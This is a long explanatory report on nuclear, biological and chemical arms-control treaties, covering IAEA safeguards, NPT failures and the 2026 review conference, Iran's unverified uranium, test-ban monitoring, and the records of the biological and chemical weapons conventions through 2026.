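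Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check nuclear material much as auditors check money. These checks, called safeguards, start with each state's report of how much material it has and where. Inspectors then measure and sample the material, seal containers, leave cameras running between visits and compare each plant's layout with the design the state submitted. The IAEA schedules its visits so that it can discover a loss of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, in time for other governments to react. Either amount is roughly what a state might need for a first bomb. In 2025 the agency's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

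The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates lighter uranium from heavier, made enrichment harder to monitor. The first enrichment plants were among the largest industrial buildings in the world and used as much electricity as a city, so hiding one was almost impossible. A centrifuge plant needs a small fraction of that power and can fit in an ordinary-looking hall or a tunnel. The same machines can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, so a state can do much of the work lawfully, under inspection, and leave others less time to respond if it later decides to build a weapon. Suppliers can still refuse to sell specialised parts, but that depends on knowing who the real buyer is.

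### Four failures and what followed

India had never joined the treaty, so it did not break it by setting off a nuclear device in May 1974. It made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had given it, using heavy water from the United States. Both countries had supplied these on the understanding that India would use them peacefully, and India called the test a peaceful explosion. The test exposed a gap in export controls, and the main exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed on a list of goods they would sell only under safeguards.

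This repair needed no amendment to the treaty, and it applied to buyers outside it. But governments can make exceptions to informal rules more easily than to a treaty. In 2008 the group exempted India from a requirement it had since adopted, that buyers place all their nuclear facilities under inspection. The United States, which wanted India as a partner, had pressed for the exemption.

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at a site the agency had been visiting for years. The earlier inspections had concentrated on what Iraq declared, and the agency had little practical means of looking for anything else.

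In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states declare far more about their nuclear industry and research. Inspectors may visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003, applied it for two periods without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021.

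By then a private network had been selling enrichment technology for years. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the 1970s. He took designs back to Pakistan and used them to build up its enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea through workshops and trading firms in several countries.

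In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which renounced its weapons programme two months later. The next year the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to outlaw this kind of trade by private groups and to control its exports. The network that supplied the parts had already been active for about fifteen years, and its customers held designs that the new law could not recover.

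North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In March 1993 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

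The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly pursuing enrichment. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. It claimed that its exit would take effect the next day because it had already served all but one day of its notice. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the UN's count of 191 parties still includes North Korea. The country tested its first nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006.

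The Security Council imposed sanctions after that test and tightened them after later ones, but North Korea did not give up its weapons. The suppliers' list, the Additional Protocol and Resolution 1540 make a secret programme harder to equip or hide. None of them stops a state from acquiring technology while it belongs to the treaty and then withdrawing, and the parties have not changed the withdrawal clause to prevent this.

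### The failed conference of 2026

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it every five years. The eleventh review conference met in New York for four weeks and ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station at Zaporizhzhia, which it occupies. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

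The main obstacle to agreement in 2026 was a sentence in the final draft declaring that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never submitted the text for adoption, so no state formally blocked it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also names the Iran conflict as the main cause, but suggests that something else might have prevented agreement even without it.

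The text had already shrunk from 13 pages to eight. According to the United Nations account, the passages removed or weakened included criticism of arsenal modernisation and expansion, and references to a successor to New START and to no first use of nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament while accusing one another of arms build-ups and secret tests.

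Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, pointed out afterwards that the failure did not change anyone's legal obligations. Such failures are not unusual, since only the conferences of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 produced an agreed final declaration on how the treaty was working. *Three Strikes*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, argues that giving up on the treaty after three failures is not an option. The next conference will be in 2031.

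The complaint about disarmament is more serious. *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), a statement to the conference by the Arms Control Association and other groups, says that none of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting its duty under Article VI. It points out that China is expanding its arsenal, France has announced an increase, and the five are not negotiating with one another. *Broken Promises on Disarmament*, from the British think tank BASIC, argues that this imbalance erodes the treaty's authority more than any single crisis.

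Few countries, if any, appear to have built a bomb because the five recognized nuclear powers had failed to disarm. India complained about unequal treatment, but it also had a nuclear-armed China on its border, and Pakistan and North Korea had their own enemies to deter. This inequality more plausibly weakens the limits by making other states less willing to accept tougher inspections or punish violators.

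### Iran after the strikes

A 2015 agreement limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then exceeded its limits in stages, reaching 60 per cent in 2021. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) cites an IAEA estimate that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. This stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount the agency uses as its benchmark for a first bomb, although Iran would normally have to enrich it further for use in weapons. Iran denies that it wants nuclear weapons.

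On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in violation of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in, bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. They later made about a dozen inspections elsewhere in the country but could not enter the bombed sites, according to TRT World's *IAEA*. The United States and Israel began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and their first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

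Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but have had no access to Iran's other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 18 November, Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told reporters that the agency could not say where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment facility at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began.

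Libnanews rightly cautions that a failure to verify Iran's nuclear material does not prove that Iran has diverted it to weapons. Grossi also said in October that he saw no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. But neither point establishes what has happened to the uranium Iran already has.

Iran and the agency disagree about what has to happen first. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said in November that inspectors could not enter the damaged facilities until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that inspections there would help the United States assess how well its weapons had worked. Grossi wants to begin with gradual technical steps, without waiting for a political agreement.

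The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, from the partisan Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News, gives the vote as 23 of 35 members in favour, with Russia, China and Niger against. At the Council's meeting in October, Russia and China voted against even the agenda. Both have a veto, so the referral is unlikely to lead to new penalties.

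Iranian politicians have debated leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Lawmakers introduced an exit bill during the war, arguing that membership had not protected Iran's nuclear sites from attack, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense debate in November, even though a new full-scale attack looked less likely after the American midterm elections. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the authorities to discuss withdrawal.

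TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reported on 23 November that, according to a senior lawmaker, parliament could quickly pass a bill to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) once the state decided to do so. The foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, then said that he knew of no such decision and that Iran remained a party to the treaty and considered itself bound by it, according to Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. That was still Iran's official position at the end of November.

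The strikes damaged plants that Iran would need to make more enriched uranium, but they also ended the inspections from which other governments had learned how much it had and where. They also weakened the case within Iran for staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Iran gains less from restraint if its inspected facilities are attacked anyway. But leaving would be dangerous, since Israel and the United States would probably treat it as a sign that Iran was building a bomb. This may be why Iranian politicians have often threatened to leave while the government has stayed in.

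### A test ban without legal force

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground, as *30 years later* (2026) by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War recounts. Negotiators began work on a complete ban in Geneva in 1994, in a forum that decides by consensus. India blocked agreement there in August 1996, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September.

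The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is unusually hard to bring into force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. The rule was meant to include every country with the means to build a bomb, but it gave each of them a veto. India was on the list even though it had said it would not sign. The NPT had needed ratification by only three named states and forty others, and it was in force within two years.

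The US Senate rejected the test ban in 1999 by 51 to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. It remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations running. The nine holdouts are Iran, Egypt and seven of the nuclear-armed states below, according to The Korea Times.

| State | Position under the NPT | Last known nuclear test | Position on the test ban |
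|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Recognised nuclear power | September 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Russia | Recognised nuclear power | October 1990 (Soviet Union) | Signed; revoked ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | Recognised nuclear power | November 1991 | Ratified |
| France | Recognised nuclear power | January 1996 | Ratified |
| China | Recognised nuclear power | July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
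| India | Never joined | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | Never joined | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Israel | Never joined | None confirmed | Signed, not ratified |
| North Korea | Announced exit in 2003 | September 2017 | Not signed |

By 14 January 2026 the world had gone eight years, four months and 11 days without a known nuclear test, the longest such period since 1945, according to *Good news* (Lendon, 2026). By December the pause had lasted more than nine years.

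### What the monitoring network can detect

The treaty's planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and more than 300 of these facilities are already operating. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground. An underground explosion pushes rock outward, while an earthquake usually makes two masses of rock slide past each other, so they produce different wave patterns. Other stations detect sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air. A fourth type samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

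North Korea's nuclear tests have been the main trial of the monitoring network. More than twenty stations detected the first test, in 2006, although its yield was below 1 kiloton and the network was far from complete. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon, a gas produced by nuclear explosions. The second test, in 2009, produced a clear seismic signal, but no station found radioactive traces. A Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after the third test, in 2013. More than a hundred stations recorded the sixth and largest test, in September 2017, which most estimates put at well over 100 kilotons.

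A hidden test on this scale is therefore very unlikely. Much smaller explosions are harder to detect, and their signals can resemble those of small earthquakes or chemical blasts. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site only once it is in force. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) points out that the states delaying ratification are therefore also blocking the best means of settling accusations.

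### Replacing tests with computers

Weapons designers used to test to develop new bombs and to check that existing ones worked. After the United States stopped testing in 1992, its laboratories built a programme called stockpile stewardship to check existing bombs without nuclear explosions. Engineers take apart sample warheads to look for ageing. Physicists fire large lasers to recreate some of the conditions in a detonation, and carry out "subcritical" experiments, in which high explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Supercomputer models combine these measurements with records of past tests. Each year the heads of the weapons laboratories assess whether the arsenal needs an explosive test, and so far they have not asked for one. France used some of its final tests in the Pacific in 1995 and 1996 to gather data for similar simulations.

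These methods lowered the temptation payoff, T in the model, for the countries that had tested the most. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45, according to Lendon, so American designers have far more data for checking their models. If everyone resumed testing, China would probably learn more per test than the United States. India objected to the ban partly because it made the established powers' advantage permanent.

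Simulation is less useful to a newcomer with no test data of its own, but a state can build a crude bomb without a nuclear test. The United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa built its six weapons without a nuclear test. Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, therefore went too far when, according to AP, he told reporters that any state developing a nuclear weapon would need to test one. A test ban is a greater obstacle to advanced designs, such as compact thermonuclear warheads, than to a first crude bomb.

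### Accusations and threats

In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing, but it was unclear what kind of test he wanted. He gave the order to the Defense Department, although the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear explosive tests. A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned work would not involve nuclear explosions. Lendon reports that Vladimir Putin responded on 5 November with instructions about preparing for Russian tests.

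In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very low-yield nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. China denies secret testing and told the NPT conference that it honours its moratorium. Russia denies similar American accusations. The Arms Control Association says that data from the monitoring network and other civilian seismic stations are inconclusive about the 2020 event, and that nobody has independently confirmed the accusations against either country. The American government may have unreleased intelligence that outsiders cannot assess.

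The dispute concerns explosions far smaller than those of the Cold War. The five recognised nuclear powers all understand the test-ban treaty to forbid any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Tests too small for the monitoring network to detect would teach designers less than full-scale ones. The greater danger is that the accusations lead to an open American or Russian test, which would be much harder to treat as an isolated breach.

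Governments could reduce this danger before the treaty enters into force. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures to show that activities at their old test sites comply with the ban. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France endorsed measures to build confidence in test monitoring, including better detection of explosions of any size. By December, Russia, China and the United States had not agreed to open their sites. Russia had not restored its ratification, and no country had openly resumed nuclear explosions.

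### Did the treaties hold the line?

*No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the NPT with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Sceptics answer that states will readily promise not to build a bomb they do not want. A nuclear programme is expensive, and many of the countries that could have afforded one in the 1960s, such as West Germany and Japan, were under American protection.

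The histories of South Korea and Taiwan support the sceptics, since NPT membership alone was not enough to restrain either. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it was still trying to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, and gave up the purchase the next year after Washington threatened to withdraw support. Taiwan was also a party when American pressure forced it to end secret nuclear work in the 1970s and again in 1988. BASIC now names South Korea and Saudi Arabia as potential "hedging" states, which might keep open the option of building a bomb. Both are parties to the treaty and depend heavily on American protection.

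But alliances cannot explain why Sweden, a neutral country that had done advanced weapons research, abandoned the option in the 1960s and signed the treaty. The NPT also made American pressure more effective. Inspections could supply evidence, and Washington could ask a government to keep its own promise, which was easier to accept than an order from a stronger country. The treaty alone probably persuaded few determined governments. It made their programmes slower and more secret, and gave others time and grounds to intervene. That was not enough when a government was willing to endure isolation, as North Korea's was.

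The 1996 test ban treaty seems to explain only some of the halts in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped before negotiations on it began, and their restraint owed much to the end of the Cold War. France and China hurried through final series of tests and stopped shortly before the treaty opened for signature, which suggests that they would have continued testing without the approaching ban. India and Pakistan stopped after 1998 without signing, under sanctions and after declaring their own moratoria. North Korea has never signed either, and it may have paused since 2017 only because its largest test had already given it what it needed.

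## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

Every party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, great powers included, gives up the weapons entirely, so neither treaty has the NPT's problem of unequal duties. The two treaties have similar aims and nearly the same members, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. Comparing their records is therefore one of the better ways to learn what inspection adds to a ban, although the comparison is imperfect because germs are also harder to inspect than chemicals.

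### A ban on use alone

Both conventions grew out of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which governments signed after gas had killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. Its parties promised not to use chemical or biological weapons in war. Many reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, and kept arsenals for that purpose.

The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, gave little protection to a country that could not retaliate. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties when Italian aircraft began to drop and spray mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in December 1935. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, had already imposed sanctions on Italy for invading. The sanctions did not cover oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

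In the Second World War, Germany murdered prisoners with gas on a vast scale, but the armies in Europe hardly used it against one another. Each side held large stocks. Germany had developed nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. President Roosevelt warned publicly in 1943 that the United States would retaliate with gas if it was attacked with gas. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies during war.

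Japan had signed but not ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol when it used gas against Chinese troops, who had no gas themselves, and dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese cities. *Do weapons prohibitions work?*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, overlooks the plague attacks when it claims that nobody has used biological weapons in combat since 1925.

Iraq and Iran were both parties to the Geneva Protocol when they went to war in 1980. Iraq used mustard gas on a large scale from 1983 and nerve agents from 1984. UN investigators confirmed the attacks, and in 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq by name but imposed no penalty. Several of its members were more worried about an Iranian victory than about the gas attacks. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand civilians. The most practical response came from exporting countries,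 which in 1985 formed the Australia Group to restrict sales of ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons, much as nuclear suppliers had done after India's nuclear test.

A ban on use therefore worked mainly between enemies who could both retaliate. To protect anyone else, governments would have to eliminate the weapons.

### A ban defined by purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans states from holding any germ or toxin of a kind or in an amount that they cannot justify for medicine, protection or other peaceful work. Lawyers call this purpose-based definition the "general purpose criterion", and the convention has no list of forbidden germs. Article I also bans equipment designed to deliver such agents in war.

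The definition suits a dual-use technology. Vaccine makers have to grow dangerous germs, and doctors inject tiny doses of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. A rule based on purpose allows both. It also covers organisms nobody had imagined in 1972, so the parties have never needed to amend the Convention to keep up with biology.

But an observer can't see what equipment is for. The same steel tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and only a government's private plans may show which. Even a government acting in good faith can come close to what the Convention forbids. In September 2001 American reporters revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Defense Department had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials called the work defensive.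 Critics replied that a bomblet is a means of delivery, which the Convention forbids whatever the builder's purpose. The United States had not included the projects in its annual reports to other parties, so critics couldn't judge them until the press revealed them.

Those reports, called confidence-building measures, are the closest the Convention comes to declarations, and many parties do not submit them. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. No state complained to the Council until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

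Western governments accepted a treaty without inspection in 1972 because they thought inspection impractical and such a treaty better than none.

### How the Soviet programme came to light

The Soviet programme expanded behind a civilian front. Much of the research took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and drugs. This cover was plausible because the ban defined weapons by their purpose, and nearly everything a visitor might have seen there also had a lawful use.

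In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980 but had no right to visit the city, and some Western scientists found the meat story credible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson did not get there to interview families until 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that nearly all had been in a narrow zone stretching downwind from the plant.

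By then two insiders had said much more. Vladimir Pasechnik, the laboratory director who defected to Britain in 1989, described Biopreparat's real work. Kanatjan Alibekov, its deputy head, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and later published a detailed account under the name Ken Alibek.

British and American experts toured four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Their hosts said all the work was defensive, but the visitors saw equipment and production capacity that did not fit this explanation and left convinced that the programme was offensive. In September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to exchange visits. Western teams visited several more civilian sites, but the arrangement broke down when they sought access to military ones.

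An accident and two defectors therefore revealed more than the Convention did. The 1991 tour is also evidence that inspections can detect a programme of that size, since the experts recognised it in only a few days while watched by hosts who were hiding things.

### The inspection protocol that failed

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Convention. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to them, and submit to an investigation if another party made a serious accusation.

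The United States rejected the draft that July and said further work on it could not solve the problem. American officials argued that a weapons laboratory could pass for a vaccine laboratory during a visit, so inspectors would miss violations and create false confidence. They also feared that visits would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. The protocol's supporters answered that visits would make cheating harder and give other governments a lawful way to ask questions.

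Both arguments have force, because they concern programmes of different sizes. An army needs many tonnes of gas to affect a battle, but it can keep a germ in a small vial and grow it when needed. Visits would rarely reveal the vial. They would be much more likely to reveal a Soviet-style complex with production halls, test sites and thousands of staff, the only kind of programme known to have broken the Convention on such a scale. China, Iran and others also disputed central parts of the text, and the American refusal spared them from having to say whether they would accept it.

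### Cheaper DNA and more capable actors

While the talks failed, working with DNA became much cheaper. DNA is a long chain of chemical units called bases, and companies make new stretches of it to order. The price fell from roughly ten dollars a base around 2000 to ten cents or less by the late 2010s. The price of reading DNA fell even faster. The first human genomes cost tens of millions of dollars or more to sequence, and a laboratory can now sequence one for a few hundred dollars.

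In 1972 only a handful of governments could have run an advanced biological weapons programme. Thousands of universities and companies can now do genetic work that once needed a national institute, and most of them have never had reason to think about an arms treaty. The Convention binds states, and each state is supposed to prevent anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons. As more people gain the ability to do so, the ban depends increasingly on how well the most careless government enforces it.

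The danger is smaller than the hundredfold fall in the price of DNA suggests, because turning DNA into a weapon still takes skills that people can learn only through long practice. DNA suppliers can also restrict access. Many of them check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is, a practice that large firms adopted voluntarily in 2009. These checks work only while buyers depend on firms that carry them out, and laboratories can now also buy machines that make short stretches of DNA in-house.

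### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference created a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group covers seven topics, including verification, scientific advice and help for poorer countries. It hoped to finish by the end of 2025. It held a long session that August, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), but was still negotiating a year later. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports only modest progress in February 2026.

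The ninth session, in August, went better. By its end, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The text on verification was almost complete, but it only set out what future discussions of verification might cover. Even if every party accepts that text, the Convention will still have no inspectors.

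NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that transfers remain contentious. Some states want easier access to materials and know-how for peaceful work, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme. The same dispute divided negotiators before 2001. Since the group works by consensus, one dissatisfied country can hold up the whole package.

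The United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* lists the group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. A review conference in 2027 will receive whatever the group produces. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events also reports that some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum, perhaps one based on the Geneva Protocol, might work better.

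### A line against mirror-image organisms

Some biologists want to rule out creating mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids to build proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would reverse this.

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. The group had 38 members, according to *Alerte à la biologie miroir* in the French research magazine CNRS Le journal. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium that escaped from a laboratory. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term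 goal until their analysis changed their minds. The group estimated that it would be at least a decade before anyone could make one.

The danger is inferred from general biology and remains unproven, because nobody can test it safely. A mirror bacterium would also find fewer nutrients it could use, which might keep it from spreading. Even so, most of the field seems persuaded. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" it should not happen.

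The Biological Weapons Convention would not prevent a laboratory from building a mirror bacterium to study the origin of life, because that purpose is peaceful. Yet an accident would be just as harmful as an attack, so the proposed limit forbids making the organism for any purpose.

A ban on mirror organisms would have one large advantage over the older bans, because no army, company or ministry has any to give up. The useful products are individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and could make better drugs, and the proposals described by The Straits Times would still allow them. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists pushing for anything from heavy restrictions to a ban. It is hard to decide where permitted work on molecules becomes forbidden work towards a cell. So far no treaty draws that line, and a single laboratory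 that ignored it could make everyone else's restraint worthless.

### How chemical inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Like the biological convention, it defines weapons by purpose, so any toxic chemical counts if someone intends to harm people with it, apart from uses such as domestic policing. It also includes lists, called schedules, of the chemicals that need the closest monitoring, which the biological convention lacks. Companies use the schedules to determine what to report, and inspectors use them to decide where to look. The general definition covers any chemicals the schedules leave out.

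| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | March 1975 | April 1997 |
| What parties report | Annual reports, which many do not submit | Stockpiles, weapons plants and industrial sites that handle certain chemicals |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes |
| Response to an accusation | Consultations, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | The same, plus a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use |
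| Destruction under inspection | None | All declared stockpiles, completed in July 2023 |

A new party has thirty days to declare its weapons and the plants that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declaration against what they find and then watch the destruction. They also routinely inspect ordinary chemical plants. At the OPCW's November 2026 conference, Britain welcomed a budget for 241 of these inspections in 2027 (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so the average plant would be inspected about once every twenty years, although the riskiest are inspected much more often.

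The Convention allows challenge inspections of suspicious undeclared sites. Any party can request one at short notice, anywhere on another party's territory, and the host may not refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. No party is known to have requested one. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if inspectors found nothing, the accused could claim to be innocent.

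Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, more than 90 per cent of which belonged to the United States and Russia. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave them until 2007 to destroy their stockpiles, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American rocket filled with nerve agent. The United States was late partly because people living near the depots objected to incinerators and won the use of a different method. Other parties to the Convention could tolerate the eleven-year delay because inspectors were monitoring the destruction.

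### Syria

Syria submitted a false declaration when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. It joined to avoid American air strikes after a sarin attack on a Damascus suburb killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence. The government denied responsibility for the attack but declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships carried away for destruction within a year. Removing so much from a country at war was a considerable success.

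But attacks continued. Some involved sarin, which Syria should no longer have had, and many involved chlorine, which it could lawfully keep because every modern country uses it to treat water. For years, inspectors reported gaps in Syria's declaration that they could not explain. A joint UN and OPCW team began identifying those responsible for the attacks, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation identify attackers in Syria itself. In 2021 they stripped Syria of its voting rights, which they had never done to a member before.

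Syria's compliance improved only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August, inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

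The inspectors had removed most of the arsenal and correctly judged that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find the rest of the arsenal while a hostile government controlled the country.

### Novichok and the lists

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. OPCW laboratories confirmed British scientists' identification of the poison, a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret.

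Using a Novichok agent as a weapon was already illegal under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general definition of a chemical weapon. But Novichok agents were not on the schedules, the Convention's lists of controlled chemicals, so no state had to declare them. In November 2019 the parties added them, in the first change to the schedules since the Convention was written. Russia supported the final decision after winning additions of its own. The Convention's procedure for updating technical details allowed the parties to do this without negotiating or ratifying a new treaty.

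The list was soon out of date again. When the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in August 2020, the OPCW found a nerve agent in his blood that was similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list. Britain now considers it highly likely that another poison, epibatidine, killed him in a Russian prison in 2024. Chemists can alter a molecule faster than 193 governments can amend a list, so the treaty still needs its purpose-based definition even though it has inspectors.

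### Tear gas in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine tests the Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on riot-control agents such as tear gas, which armies have long resisted. The United States used tear gas widely in Vietnam and maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not forbid it. The 1993 Convention settled the argument by letting police use riot-control agents but banning them as a method of warfare.

Ukraine says it has recorded more than 14,000 Russian attacks with riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals since 2022, and that soldiers needed medical care after about 3,000 of them. Britain and the United States also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

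The physical evidence is strongest for tear gas. OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had independently identified the tear gas CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. OPCW (2025), which covered three incidents in the Dnipropetrovsk region in October 2024, also confirmed CS. But the inspectors had come to provide technical assistance and had no mandate to identify who had dropped the grenades.

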